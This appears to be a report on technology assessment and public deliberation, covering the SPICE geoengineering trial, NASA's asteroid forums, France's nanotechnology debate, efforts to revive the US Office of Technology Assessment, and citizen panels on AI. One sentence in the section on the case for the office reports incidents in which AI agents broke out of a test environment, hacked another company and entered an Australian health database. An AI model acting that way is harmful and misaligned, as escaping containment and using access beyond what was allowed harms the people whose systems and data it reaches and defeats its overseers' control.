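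The water used in the trial would have evaporated before it reached the ground. Stilgoe (2015), in *Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation*, reports a strong consensus at the time that the trial was not particularly risky and broke no established ethical rules. It would probably have passed a conventional risk assessment. But the researchers called it the first field test of a geoengineering technology in Britain, and campaign groups from several countries objected to what it might lead to. The groups told the minister responsible for climate policy that the trial would distract from deep cuts in emissions and make Britain look insincere in climate negotiations.

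The research councils withheld funding for the trial until it had gone through a "stage gate", a review that a project must pass before it can continue. The panel met in June 2011 and consisted of an aerospace engineer, an atmospheric scientist, someone from civil society and two social scientists. Macnaghten, who chaired it, lists the five criteria and the results in *Practising responsibility at a UK Funding body* (2023).

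| What the panel wanted to see | Result |
|---|---|
| The trial is safe, and the team has identified and managed the main risks, which are acceptable | Passed |
| The trial complies with the relevant regulations | Passed |
| The team can explain the project's nature and purpose clearly to outsiders | Passed, pending further work |
| The team has described possible future uses and their impacts, and can review them as new information emerges | Passed, pending further work |
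| The team has ways to understand what the public and stakeholders think of those uses and impacts | Passed, pending further work |

The last three criteria went well beyond the physical risks of a balloon and a hose, but they mostly concerned what the researchers had explained, described or arranged. A team could meet the third criterion by stating its purpose clearly, even if that purpose was bad. None of the five criteria required the panel to decide whether anyone should develop the technology.

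The members of the public came closer to that question. *Deliberating Stratospheric Aerosols for Climate Geoengineering and the SPICE Project* (Pidgeon, Parkhill and colleagues, 2013) describes the workshops that the review drew on. The workshops brought together 32 people in Cardiff, Norwich and Nottingham, and lasted a day and a half in each city. Recruiters approached people in public places and told them only that the subject was how society should respond to climate change. On the first day, participants learned about several kinds of geoengineering. On the second, they heard about the trial, wrote their own questions and put them to an engineer from the project.

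Participants asked about safety, including whether the gas in the balloon might burn, as in the Hindenburg disaster. They also asked why the researchers and funders had chosen this line of work, and whether it was needed on top of efforts to reduce carbon. One participant thought it wasteful to design a delivery system before anyone knew whether the technique worked. David Keith, the most prominent geoengineering researcher of the time, criticised the trial on similar grounds. He said that spraying was already cheap, that the trial could only make it a little cheaper, and that the real problems were who would control it and what it would do to the environment.

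Almost all the participants would have allowed the trial if it was safe and the researchers were open about it. Very few were comfortable with actually using the particles. They thought the technique would not address the cause of climate change and doubted that countries would ever agree on how to govern it. Pidgeon and colleagues told the panel not to treat this reluctant acceptance of one test as support for geoengineering.

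The panel was satisfied with the work on public views but asked the team to consult stakeholders such as environmental groups as well. It also wanted the researchers to use the workshop findings when planning how to communicate with people near the site, and to keep the project's risks, ethics and social aspects under review in a "living document". The participants had asked why anyone should do this research and what would come next. The panel took these questions seriously and turned them into continuing duties for the research team, but it did not change the project's aim.

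The trial never took place. *Geoengineering experiment cancelled amid patent row* (Cressey, 2012) reported on 15 May that the researchers had abandoned it amid questions about a patent application for some of the technology. According to SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments*, the project's leader, Matthew Watson, cited the lack of international agreement on how to govern such research and a possible conflict of interest, because two team members had applied for a patent on a hose-delivery system before SPICE began. Pidgeon and colleagues date the cancellation to June and attribute it mainly to the patent.

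The review therefore did not stop the trial, and the panel had not rejected it, but the review may have contributed indirectly to the cancellation. Because the councils were withholding the money, the balloon was still on the ground when the patent became a problem. Watson's concern about governance also matched one of the participants' main worries, though he could have taken it from many other people. Patents had hardly come up in the workshops, although some participants were suspicious of commercial interests. The cancellation affected only the field trial, and SPICE itself ran until 2013.

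The 32 participants' willingness to allow the trial also depended on what the researchers asked them. In December 2012 Macnaghten reported on seven discussion groups that considered a future in which countries used solar geoengineering. These groups were much more sceptical. They thought solar geoengineering would treat only the symptom, that people would learn its effects only by using it, and that it would leave no room for dissent. Macnaghten concluded that it is hard to govern research separately from deployment. If so, a funder that asks people only about the next small experiment may get their consent at every step towards something they do not want.

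British funders have kept consulting the public on solar radiation management, and the Natural Environment Research Council (NERC) published another dialogue in May 2026. NERC (2026) wants decisions to be "grounded in evidence without advocacy". It plans to develop a framework for the research with the government, another public funding agency and the scientists who have already won awards, so the first awards apparently came before the framework.

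### NASA's asteroid forums, 2014

In the United States, supporters of participatory assessment had set up a network called Expert and Citizen Assessment of Science and Technology (ECAST). Its founders included the Woodrow Wilson Center, Boston's Museum of Science, the Loka Institute and the Consortium for Science, Policy and Outcomes (CSPO) at Arizona State University. Sclove, who promoted the network in 2010, thought an organisation outside Congress could experiment more freely than a new OTA and would have more say over its topics. ECAST could also work for federal agencies, as it did for NASA.

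NASA was planning the Asteroid Redirect Mission, which would bring asteroid material into orbit around the Moon for astronauts to study. Under Option A, a spacecraft would capture a whole asteroid about ten metres across. Under Option B, it would pick up a boulder several metres wide from a much larger asteroid. Before choosing, NASA asked ECAST to find out what citizens thought of the two options, and of ways to detect asteroids and protect the Earth from them.

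More than 250 people aged 18 to 82 took part in one-day forums in Phoenix and Boston or a week-long online forum in November 2014, according to CSPO's *Informing NASA's Asteroid Initiative*. Outside accounts give lower figures. Brookings' *NASA considers public values in its Asteroid Initiative* mentions 100 citizens, and *Why NASA's Asteroid Redirect Mission Failed*, an article in the newsletter Taming Complexity, mentions 200 people in two locations. The online participants probably account for part of the difference.

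In early 2015 NASA chose Option B, which participants had favoured by a wide margin. Cowing (2015), a blogger who follows the agency, suggested in *NASA Pays For Decision Making Advice On A Decision It Already Made* that the exercise had come too late to matter. But ECAST (2015) states that NASA's managers had received preliminary results before they decided, although Tomblin, Worthington and colleagues (2015) did not complete the final report, *Informing NASA's Asteroid Initiative*, until 30 August, months after the announcement.

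Those early results gave the participants a chance to influence NASA's choice, but they do not show that the participants did so. NASA was carrying out technical assessments of both options, which could have led it to choose the boulder anyway. With only two options, it could still easily have made the same choice as the participants while ignoring them. Influence would be more evident if, for instance, managers had been leaning towards the whole asteroid until they saw the results. ECAST says the detailed analysis will help NASA plan future missions, but it reports the match without offering such evidence, so it is safest to conclude only that NASA agreed with the participants.

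The organisers have also suggested a connection with the agency's work on protecting the Earth. CSPO's *A Participatory Technology Assessment of NASA's Asteroid Initiative* lists a 2018 event under the heading of influence on NASA's planetary defence office, but does not identify anything the office decided or did differently.

Participants had less room to discuss purposes here than in the British workshops. Choosing between a whole asteroid and a boulder is a question of means, because both options assume that NASA should bring rock to the Moon. Issues in Science and Technology's *How Would You Defend the Planet From Asteroids?*, which draws on the experiences of NASA staff, organisers and participants, says citizens weighed in on "some technical decisions". They could apply their values to these decisions, for example in judging how much risk to accept for a given scientific return, but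 NASA did not ask them whether the mission was worth the money.

Taming Complexity argues that NASA ran the forums well but "tacked on" the exercise to an existing process, and that a single assessment was too small to affect public support. The mission never flew, and NASA might have learned more about the mission's prospects by asking people whether they wanted it.

### The French national debate, 2009 and 2010

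In 2009 several French ministries asked the National Commission for Public Debate, an independent body better known for consultations on railways and power lines, to organise a debate on the general options for developing and regulating nanotechnology. This remit was wide enough for people to ask what nanotechnology was for and whether France needed it. The organising commission, led by Jean Bergougnoux, a former head of the state electricity and railway companies, planned 17 meetings around the country between October 2009 and February 2010, all open to the public.

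The most vocal opponents belonged to Pièces et main d'œuvre, an activist group from Grenoble, where the state had helped to build a large nanotechnology centre. They argued that ministers were consulting people about a choice the government had already made. The centre had opened in 2006, and in May 2009, five months before the first meeting, the government had announced a plan called Nano-INNOV to turn nanotechnology research into products. The activists' slogan was "participer, c'est accepter" (to take part is to accept), because they thought the debate could now serve only to make the public accept the technology, and that anyone who took part was helping to do this.

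Protesters shouted down speakers in Grenoble and elsewhere. The organisers abandoned some meetings and replaced others with closed discussions that people could follow online. They replied that anyone could come and argue for a halt to nanotechnology, that the state still had choices to make about research and regulation, and that the protesters were preventing other citizens from speaking.

The activists were largely right about the funding. The ministries had promised to listen, but they had not held back any research programme until the outcome was known. Even the main safeguard that followed, a requirement that companies declare the nanomaterials they make or import, did not originate in the debate. Parliament had adopted it as an aim in August 2009, in the environmental law that provided for the debate.

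Their claim that taking part means accepting a technology was too strong. Participants in the SPICE workshops remained uncomfortable with geoengineering, and the researchers told the funders so. The organisers could also fairly complain that the people who lost their chance to speak may have included other opponents of nanotechnology. But promising everyone a chance to speak did not answer the charge that nobody with power was waiting for the result. Sclove warned in 2010 against using participation to give "a veneer of legitimacy to predetermined government decisions", and the French organisers could not show that they were not doing this.

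### What separated the French debate from the others

In Britain and the United States, the bodies seeking advice still had a specific decision to make. EPSRC had not written its call, the research councils were withholding money from the balloon, and NASA was studying two options. Participants could see which decision their views were meant to inform, although in NASA's case those views may not have affected it. Doubleday and Teubner found that whenever a British dialogue had a positive impact, the relevant decision makers had been involved in some way. The French commission, by contrast, had to pass its findings to ministries that were already pursuing their own plans.

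The organisers of the other three exercises also chose or recruited their participants. Pidgeon and colleagues acknowledge that this method gives a voice to people who seldom speak about science but leaves out committed supporters and opponents. SPICE also had fierce critics, who wrote to a minister but were not in the workshops. The British discussions were therefore calm partly because of who was invited, and an open meeting on geoengineering might have gone much like the one in Grenoble.

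The questions also differed in scope. A funder can act on a preference for diagnosis over theranostics because it controls that choice, whereas no single agency could have acted on a French verdict against nanotechnology. The narrower question made the advice usable, but it also excluded the French activists' main objection, because EPSRC's list of six options did not include rejecting nanotechnology altogether.

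## Assessment bodies now working on AI, and the bill to rebuild one in the United States

The consultations on nanotechnology, geoengineering and asteroids were temporary. AI changes from month to month, so it helps to have an organisation with permanent staff who can return to the subject. Several European parliaments have permanent assessment offices, the US Congress has a unit inside its audit agency, and governments have set up two international groups of experts. Their mandates mostly cover effects and risks, although some leave more room than others for questions of purpose.

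### Parliamentary offices in Europe

The EPTA network, whose members protested against the closure of the Danish Board in 2011, publishes joint reports in which its member offices describe the situation in their own countries. The 2023 report covered generative AI, and the 2024 report covered AI and democracy. The 2024 report comes closer to the question of purpose, because it considers how AI affects something people value for its own sake. But parliamentary offices are unlikely to dispute that democracy is worth keeping, so they are left to discuss how AI might help or harm it.

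The German Bundestag's assessment office has shown that such work can be quick. The office published a study of ChatGPT and similar language models in April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. OTA's reports, by comparison, took more than two years on average. The German study covered how the models work and their possible uses and effects. The parliamentary committee that had requested it discussed the subject with experts in public the same month.

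The Dutch interior ministry asked the Rathenau Institute, the national technology assessment body, to study generative AI. The institute published its findings in December 2023, and the government set out its policy on generative AI in January 2024. The study was therefore well timed to influence ministers, much as ECAST's early results reached NASA before it chose between its two asteroid missions.

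Neither sequence shows that a legislature decided anything differently. National parliaments also had limited control over the main law, the EU's AI Act. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and negotiators agreed on it in December 2023. The Act sorts uses of AI largely by the risk they pose and bans a few. A national office that reported in 2023 could still advise on how its country should apply the Act or what it should spend on AI research, but it was too late to suggest organising the law around anything other than risk.

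### Two international bodies

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the International AI Safety Report bring together experts to summarise research for governments, but their mandates differ in ways that matter for questions about AI's purposes.

| | UN scientific panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | UN General Assembly, August 2025 | Governments at the Bletchley Park summit, November 2023 |
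| Experts | 40 members serving in a personal capacity | About 100 contributors, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio |
| Subject | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and ways to manage the risks |
| Outside its remit | Military AI and policy prescriptions | Specialised AI systems and policy recommendations |

The Safety Report is designed to assess risk. A minister can use it to learn how AI might help someone build a weapon and how well safeguards work. It mentions benefits, but its mandate does not include weighing them against one another or considering whether a government should want more capable models.

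The UN panel has a wider subject because it also covers opportunities, and nobody can describe an opportunity without some idea of what it is for. The General Assembly asked for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can't tell governments what to do, but it could still compare competing purposes, as OTA did in *Critical Connections*. The exclusion of military AI is a more serious limit, because it bars the panel from considering whether machines should select human targets, which is among the most disputed questions about what AI is for.

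Both groups also work mainly from existing research. If scientists publish far more on what models can do than on what people want from them, a faithful summary will have the same imbalance.

### The Government Accountability Office

Critics of OTA thought the General Accounting Office could do OTA's work. That office, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), formed a division for Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics in 2019.

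GAO published close to 40 technology assessments between 2019 and September 2025, according to a statement quoted in *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025), an article in the newspaper Capitol Hill Citizen. That is about six a year, compared with OTA's two dozen full reports. The division also advises committees informally and writes short explainers called Spotlights, including a two-page one on AI agents from September 2025. In November 2024 GAO issued the first of a planned annual series on technologies that could affect Americans' lives within ten years.

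GAO considers this enough. Its chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, told Duffany that the agency offers "comprehensive products and services to meet almost any congressional S&T need". In 1995, Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican on OTA's board, doubted that GAO could take over OTA's work. Only 4 per cent of GAO's staff had doctorates then, compared with 58 per cent at OTA, and he described GAO's traditions as those of an auditor. GAO has since hired more scientists and engineers, so the figures are out of date.

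His point about traditions may still hold. The Federation of American Scientists, which campaigns for a new office, says in *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act* that GAO mainly evaluates programmes that are already running. An evaluator normally starts from the goals Congress gave a programme and checks whether the programme meets them. This work is valuable, but it encourages questions about means rather than purposes.

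The division is also exposed to GAO's political troubles. In 2025 House Republicans proposed cutting GAO's budget by 49 per cent. Gene Dodaro, then head of the agency, warned that he would have to reduce the staff by 63 per cent, stop all work that committees had requested and curtail investment in science and technology. Congress rejected the cut that November and kept the budget roughly level. Daniel Schuman, who runs the American Governance Institute and wants a separate office, had told Duffany that most members would be preoccupied with whether GAO could stay independent of the White House. A dispute about auditing could thus have deprived Congress of its technology assessors as well. But a separate office can be vulnerable too, since Congress defunded OTA in 1995 even though it was independent of GAO.

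Two proposals would instead strengthen the existing arrangements. The *Tech FUTURES Act fact sheet* (2026) describes a plan for Congress to authorise GAO's division by law for ten years. The division would tell members at the start of each Congress which subjects it could analyse for them, and it would recruit specialists in AI and other fields. The *Tech CONNECT Act fact sheet* (2026) describes a congressional science and technology adviser who would direct members to the right expert at GAO or the Congressional Research Service. The adviser would also hold monthly off-the-record briefings with leading figures from industry and academia. Members may speak more freely off the record, but the public would not learn which companies attended or what they advised.

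### From the 2019 attempt to the 2026 bill

Supporters of OTA came closest to reviving it in 2019. That May, House Democrats were proposing $6 million for the office in their fiscal year 2020 spending bill (Cahlink, 2019, *Democrats may revive think tank that Gingrich killed*). The House approved the money, but the Senate removed it. Mark Takano, a California Democrat, also introduced a bill to rename the office and revise its duties.

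Co-sponsors of that bill then fell from 51 in 2019 to 31 in the next Congress and 11 in the one after that, according to Duffany. Only one of the 51 was a Republican. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats again asked for $6 million but did not get it.

On 29 October 2026 Takano tried again with the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act, H.R. 10946. His co-sponsors were three Democrats and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had led a House task force on AI. Will (2026), in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*, pointed out on 2 November that Congress had only about two months left to pass it. Any bill that has not passed lapses when the new Congress begins in January, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

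### How the bill answers the complaints about OTA

As Will describes the bill, the new office would have to answer questions within two weeks and coordinate with GAO and the Congressional Research Service. It could employ scientists and engineers on leave from universities, companies or research groups for up to a year. The bill specifies no funding.

The provisions for coordination and temporary staff also appear in an earlier bill that Takano introduced in July 2023, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023). That bill amends the 1972 Act rather than replacing it, and its changes closely match the old complaints.

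| Complaint about OTA | Response | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Its reports came too late | Answers within two weeks | 2026 |
| Its reports came too late | Release of preliminary findings, and quick briefings without the board's review | 2023 |
| Ordinary members could not use it | Any member may request a study | 2023 |
| It repeated other agencies' work | A duty to coordinate with GAO and the Congressional Research Service | 2023 and 2026 |
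| It favoured one party | As far as practicable, equal numbers of studies for members of each party | 2023 |

The rule on requests is the most important change because it would give ordinary members a reason to value the office. Takano's 2019 bill would already have let every member make requests, according to a summary by AIP's FYI, *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act*. In the 2023 version, the board would review each request and the office would decide whether to accept it. The office would also have to explain its decision to the member as far as practicable, which might make refusals less disappointing to the many members who received them.

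The rule on party balance would protect the office from the charge that it worked mainly for Democrats, but it could be awkward to apply. Nearly all the co-sponsors of these bills have been Democrats, and Democrats may also make most of the requests. The office would then have to turn down useful studies for Democrats because Republicans had not asked for enough.

The 2023 bill would also change who appoints the board. The Speaker and the minority leader would jointly choose the House members, and the two party leaders in the Senate would do the same there. This would give the minority more say, but the House's seats could still be left empty, as they were in 1995, if the two leaders could not agree on names.

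Members could appear before the board once a year to suggest subjects. The board would report annually to the appropriations subcommittees on how many requests it had received and what had become of them. OTA's defenders could have used such figures in 1995, though the figures would be just as useful to opponents if few members had made requests.

### Citizens, ethics and goals

The 2023 bill would require the office to publish the findings of its completed studies, but it gives the public no role in producing them. It contains nothing about citizen panels or ethics.

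This is a choice, because reformers had recommended otherwise. In 2020 Schuman and Zach Graves, who co-wrote the 2019 essay on ethics in technology assessment, made six recommendations for a modern office, which Duffany quotes. The 2023 bill plainly includes two of them, faster reports and better access for ordinary members. It partly includes a third, a stronger director, by letting staff give briefings without asking the board. It leaves out the other three, which were to cover non-technical values such as ethics, borrow participatory methods from abroad, and put more emphasis on economic analysis and market-oriented approaches.

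Under the bill, the office would give members, on request, objective policy options on "how the Members may achieve goals with respect to science and technology policy". Members would supply the goals and the office would look for the means. The 1972 Act, which refers to "requisite goals", divides the work in the same way.

Opening the office to requests from every member could still make questions of purpose more common. A committee chair usually wants help with a bill, but a member without one might ask what AI research the public should pay for, or which of its possible benefits should come first. The 2023 text does not forbid such a request. However, the office could give priority to subjects that its board thought most relevant and important, and the board would consist of members of Congress, whose predecessors disliked being told which subjects to consider.

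Some supporters of the bill already talk about what technology is for. In the sponsors' announcement, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (Rep. Don Beyer's office, 2026), Sean Casten of Illinois asked how many technologies with "truly revolutionary potential" Congress had failed to fund in favour of "less useful dead ends". His question is about development priorities, but calling a technology less useful requires a view of its purpose. Gil Ruiz of the Federation of American Scientists spoke of "right-sizing technology's role in society", which raises a very broad question of purpose.

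The main campaign for the office is narrower. On 19 November 2026 a coalition that included Graves, Schuman and the computer scientist Edward Felten wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress. Their letter, published as the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter* (2026), lists four decisions Congress faces on AI. These decisions give a fair idea of the questions a new office would receive first, and each can be sorted by the four questions set out earlier for nursing robots.

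| Decision named in the letter | Type | A question of purpose it leaves aside |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to override state AI laws | Means | Which interests should AI law put first? |
| How to set export controls on chips and models | Means | Should the country aim to stay ahead in AI? |
| How to power the data centres AI demands | Means | Is this the best use of so much electricity? |
| How to protect children and workers | Risk | Which work should people keep even if AI can do it? |

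Three of the decisions concern means, one concerns risk and none concerns purpose. Two are borderline. Overriding state laws is partly about who should govern AI, but I count it as means because federal and state rules are alternative ways of regulating AI. Export controls also limit harm, so they could count as risk. Counting both as risk would give three decisions about risk, one about means and still none about purpose.

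The signatories write that each decision "turns on contested technical facts", such as what AI systems can do and whether someone could evade a control. Only part of each decision depends on such facts. Engineers can estimate how much electricity a data centre will use and where it might come from, but their estimates will not settle whether households should pay higher bills to supply it.

Graves has argued elsewhere that assessments should explain the values at stake, so the narrow focus probably reflects tactics more than conviction. The coalition's member organisations disagree about how to govern AI. They could agree that Congress needs "independent experts to check the facts", but might not have agreed on much more. OTA adopted neutrality for similar reasons.

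### The case for the office

The strongest argument for the bill is that members of Congress now depend on the companies they are supposed to regulate. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) reports that six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members. Like OTA's founders, the coalition worries about relying on federal agencies, but it also worries about relying on the industry's thousands of researchers.

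In the Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026), Kate Kohn gives the example of draft bills that AI companies' lobbyists were circulating in Congress. One would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. An independent office could tell members which plausible accidents would fall below that threshold, and whether anyone could foresee the larger ones in time. Members would then understand the threshold before voting on it, though they would still have to decide how much harm to accept.

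Kohn also mentions incidents in 2026 in which AI agents broke out of their test environment and hacked another company, and entered an Australian health database. She quotes Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, who wants to "dramatically increase the base knowledge of Congress". Jon Peha, a former chief technologist of the Federal Communications Commission, made a more modest claim to Duffany, that members "can and should disagree on national priorities and policies" but need a shared understanding of the present situation and their choices. On this view, the office would help democratic debate about ends by removing disputes about facts, so it would help least when people disagree because they want different things from the technology.

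The coalition also argues that Congress has tried the substitutes for two decades. Its members accept that GAO and the Congressional Research Service do useful work, but think "their culture, focus, and mission" prevent them from replacing OTA. The Federation of American Scientists adds that the Research Service has to respond quickly on every subject before Congress, while the new office could combine quick answers with longer studies of technology's place in society.

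### The case against

Opponents can reply that GAO already does much of this and could do more with the same money. They can also cite a 2019 study for Congress by the National Academy of Public Administration, which recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service (CRS) and adding a science adviser, much as the proposals of July 2026 would. But the study is weaker evidence against re-establishing OTA than it seems, because the Academy did not evaluate that option. CRS notes that the Academy left it out because Congress had been building up GAO's capability since 2002.

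The two-week deadline creates a harder problem. It should make the office more useful to ordinary members, and Erica Goldman of the Federation of American Scientists argues that a new office will last only if it builds both demand and trust from the start. But an office that spends most of its time answering members' questions will look much like the Congressional Research Service. The charge of duplication helped to close OTA in 1995, even though its long studies were quite unlike the Research Service's answers. A new office would have to protect some staff from daily requests, or it would be unable to produce the long studies that distinguish it. *Critical Connections*, OTA's best study of competing purposes, took about three years.

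Temporary staff from industry are another weakness. The office would probably need them, because few people understand the most advanced models without having worked for the companies that build them. But an engineer who will return to an AI company within a year has reason not to offend it. The 2023 bill left the rules for these appointments to the board. If the office is meant to free Congress from depending on industry, those rules deserve more attention than the sponsors have given them in public.

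The bill's supporters also have to secure funding. The coalition is asking for $20 million, well above the earlier requests for $6 million. It calculates that OTA's last full budget was worth $48 million in today's dollars, so the new office would start with about two-fifths of that.

Congress never repealed the 1972 Act, so it could fund the office without passing the bill. The coalition wants it to do so as soon as the temporary funding law expires in December. This is the quickest route, but the old rules on requests would apply until Congress changed them, so the office would start with the same narrow group of clients that OTA had when it closed.

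## Citizen panels and company consultations on what AI should do

Mark Takano's 2023 bill for a new assessment office gave the public no part in the office's studies. Other organisations have asked people about AI directly, including Belgium's government in 2024, a Swiss university in 2025, and the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, which consulted people about the rules their models follow. These exercises varied in size and method, but the topics open to participants matter most here, because asking how a model should behave is different from asking what AI should be developed for.

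### Behaviour and purpose

Rules about behaviour set out how a model should respond to requests. A company can write and revise them without changing its plans for the next model. Decisions about purpose determine which systems a company or a state develops, whom it wants them to help, and how quickly it develops them. The same subject can raise both kinds of question.

| Subject | How should a model behave? | What should AI be developed for? |
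|---|---|---|
| Politics | Should a chatbot write a speech for a cause that most people dislike? | Should anyone build AI designed to change how people vote? |
| Medicine | Should it name a likely illness or send the user to a doctor? | Should research money go to new medicines before digital companions? |
| Work | Should an AI agent ask before it cancels an order? | Should AI take over whole jobs, or only the paperwork in them? |

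People's values affect their answers in both columns, and a rule about behaviour can also affect what a product is for. For example, a company that forbade its chatbot to act as a user's romantic partner would be giving up one use of the product. But a company could adopt every rule the public asked for and still train its next model for the same customers on the same schedule.

### A government panel in Belgium, 2024

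During Belgium's presidency of the Council of the European Union in the first half of 2024, its foreign ministry convened 60 citizens to discuss AI. The Belgian presidency's report, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), combines the citizens' own text with the organisers' account of their method. The organisers wrote to 16,200 randomly chosen people, and 1,170 offered to take part. From these they drew a panel that roughly matched the population, with extra places for young people, many of whom could vote in a European election for the first time. Over three weekends between February and April, the citizens tried out AI applications, questioned speakers, and wrote and approved nine messages.

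The organisers asked the citizens how they viewed the further development of AI in Europe, what risks and opportunities it brought, and what European politicians and companies should focus on over the next five years. They wanted a general vision because detailed advice might soon be out of date. Missions Publiques, the consultancy that ran the panel, describes the result in *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence* as a view of "what is and is not desirable" in the development of AI.

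The citizens wrote that AI should help people at work without replacing them, and that employers should not treat the time it saves purely as a way to cut costs. Teachers, for example, could spend less time on administration and more with their students. The citizens also wanted substantial investment in AI for scientific research, which they called the real meaning of "AI for the common good".

Their most far-reaching idea came from a discussion of AI's use of energy and water. They started from the principle that polluters should pay, but decided that an AI system's value to society mattered even more. Health care, they reasoned, could justify its environmental impact because it saves lives. They proposed a European regulation that would assess uses of AI against set criteria and fine suppliers whose products failed, partly to deter companies from launching "useless applications". Officials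 would then have to judge which uses of AI are worth having. The EU's AI Act focuses on risk and mostly does not require that judgment.

They were less sure about economic power. They observed that a few companies, mostly outside Europe, decide the direction of AI, and they thought such monopolies could endanger democracy. But they said they had not fully developed their view and asked for a separate citizen panel on the subject.

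Petit and Oleart (2026), who both observed the panel closely, give a much more critical account in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*. They argue that its remit assumed AI would go on developing, so participants could discuss how to encourage that development but not whether to contest it. They call the exercise "citizenwashing", meaning that an institution creates the impression of acting for the public without seriously considering what the public says. In their view, the panel helped build support for EU policies that large technology companies had already influenced.

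More than 40 experts informed the citizens. They came largely from research, consulting and business, and Petit and Oleart noticed no trade unions or critical digital rights groups among them. They also report that a reading list included books by the president of Microsoft and the head of Microsoft's AI division. During a session on defence, a participant pointed out that speakers often mentioned the war in Ukraine but not Israel's use of AI against Palestinians, and a moderator cut the participant off.

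The most damaging observation is that the organisers changed the choice of speakers for the last weekend because they worried that participants had been very critical of AI in the early sessions and wanted to "re-balance" this. The change would have been reasonable if the programme had been one-sided, but according to Petit and Oleart, the experts had not directly attacked AI, so the organisers seem to have been correcting the citizens' opinions.

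Even so, the steering was far from complete. Petit and Oleart write that the citizens' economic proposals were mostly about private investment, low taxes and partnerships with business, and paid little attention to wider social and environmental effects. The citizens did want Europe to invest more and compete with other powers, but they also proposed taxing profits from the use of AI, suggested a universal basic income, and devoted one of their nine messages to AI's environmental footprint. We can't know what they would have written after hearing different speakers.

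The organisers' answer to the charge of framing was that they deliberately began without a formal presentation on AI, because any presentation would have imposed a framework, and let the citizens' concerns determine the themes. Petit and Oleart reply that this left the early discussions without a shared understanding of the subject, and that the demonstrations of AI products probably filled the gap. Both points are plausible. The Danish consensus conferences dealt with the problem by giving the panel a background paper that a steering committee with varied interests had checked.

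The panel's effect is hard to find. The citizens were surprised that the AI Act treated deepfakes (realistic fake images and recordings) as a low risk, and they asked for a higher classification, but EU negotiators had agreed on the Act more than two months before the panel first met. Belgium's foreign ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, wrote that the citizens' vision would inspire the European Commission and the Belgian government and "inform their policies". Petit and Oleart conclude that the organisers never intended the panel to serve a concrete policy aim. The citizens seem to have anticipated this, since they asked decision makers in their introduction to follow up their work.

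### An assembly in French-speaking Switzerland, 2025

The EPFL AI Center, part of the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, organised a citizens' assembly with the University of Geneva in November 2025. The centre introduces the project on its web page, *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, with a question about purpose: "what role do we want it to play?" It published the results in February 2026 in *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence*.

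The organisers wrote to 7,000 people across the region. A survey about AI drew 734 responses, and 177 of the respondents were willing and able to attend for four days. A weighted lottery selected 40 people with a fairly even mix of ages, sexes, education levels and political views. They heard from experts and two members of the national parliament, then identified eight groups of issues and reduced them to five. On the last day they drafted proposals, 20 by the organisers' count.

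Participants agreed that AI should serve human beings, and summed up their attitude as "AI, good servant, bad master". They did not want an "all-AI" world, and wanted to limit how far AI systems can make decisions on their own and to leave everyone free not to use AI. They also proposed more public money for sports clubs, scouts, theatre and other activities where people meet in person.

The British research council that consulted people on nanomedicine could not have acted on this last proposal. The Swiss participants could answer a question about AI by asking for something other than AI, partly because no funder or ministry had limited the subject to what it could act on. But this also meant nobody was waiting for the result. The organisers call the proposals a "working basis" for academic, institutional and political discussion, and they were still exploring how to bring them into future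 debates.

Some proposals were about development priorities. Participants asked for a federal AI office and lasting public funding for AI research, citing as examples EPFL itself, other Swiss universities and Apertus, an open Swiss language model. They also wanted a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. A national parliament could adopt any of these measures, though only the levy would put direct pressure on companies' choices.

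The request to fund EPFL deserves some caution, because EPFL's AI centre organised and partly funded the assembly, and EPFL professor Marcel Salathé gave the introductory talk. But participants might have preferred universities regardless of who taught them, since 57 per cent of respondents to the earlier survey already trusted universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10 per cent for technology companies. Participants also rated EPFL's neutrality very highly in a final questionnaire, but people cannot easily tell what an organiser has left out.

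On average, participants said they viewed AI more favourably by the end. They may have learned more about it, or the choice of speakers may have contributed. An organiser that develops AI cannot rule out the second explanation just by showing that participants were satisfied.

### Similar exercises elsewhere

In Ireland, an organisation that brings together patients, scientists and industry convened a jury of 24 people on AI in health care between September and December 2024. According to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025), the jury made 25 recommendations, asked for strong legislation, and believed that AI in health care "should always work alongside humans". This is close to what the Belgian and Swiss participants wanted, although the three groups met separately and discussed different subjects. It is also quite vague, because almost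 any company could say that its product works alongside people, even if customers use the product to reduce their staff.

Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an American exercise in October 2025 that had a narrower subject. In it, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed the proposals in a Colorado law on AI. The law covers algorithms that make predictions and decisions, but not generative AI. Participants could therefore give lawmakers useful advice on specific safeguards, but the discussion did not cover the most advanced models.

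Several groups now want larger citizen deliberations on AI. On 9 June 2026 an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly on how the country should deal with AI, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ireland is a promising place to try this because its earlier assemblies on marriage and abortion led to referendums. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* makes a similar case for Britain, based on a one-day meeting of 99 people. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants to make citizen deliberation part of international AI governance.

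### How OpenAI turned rankings into rules

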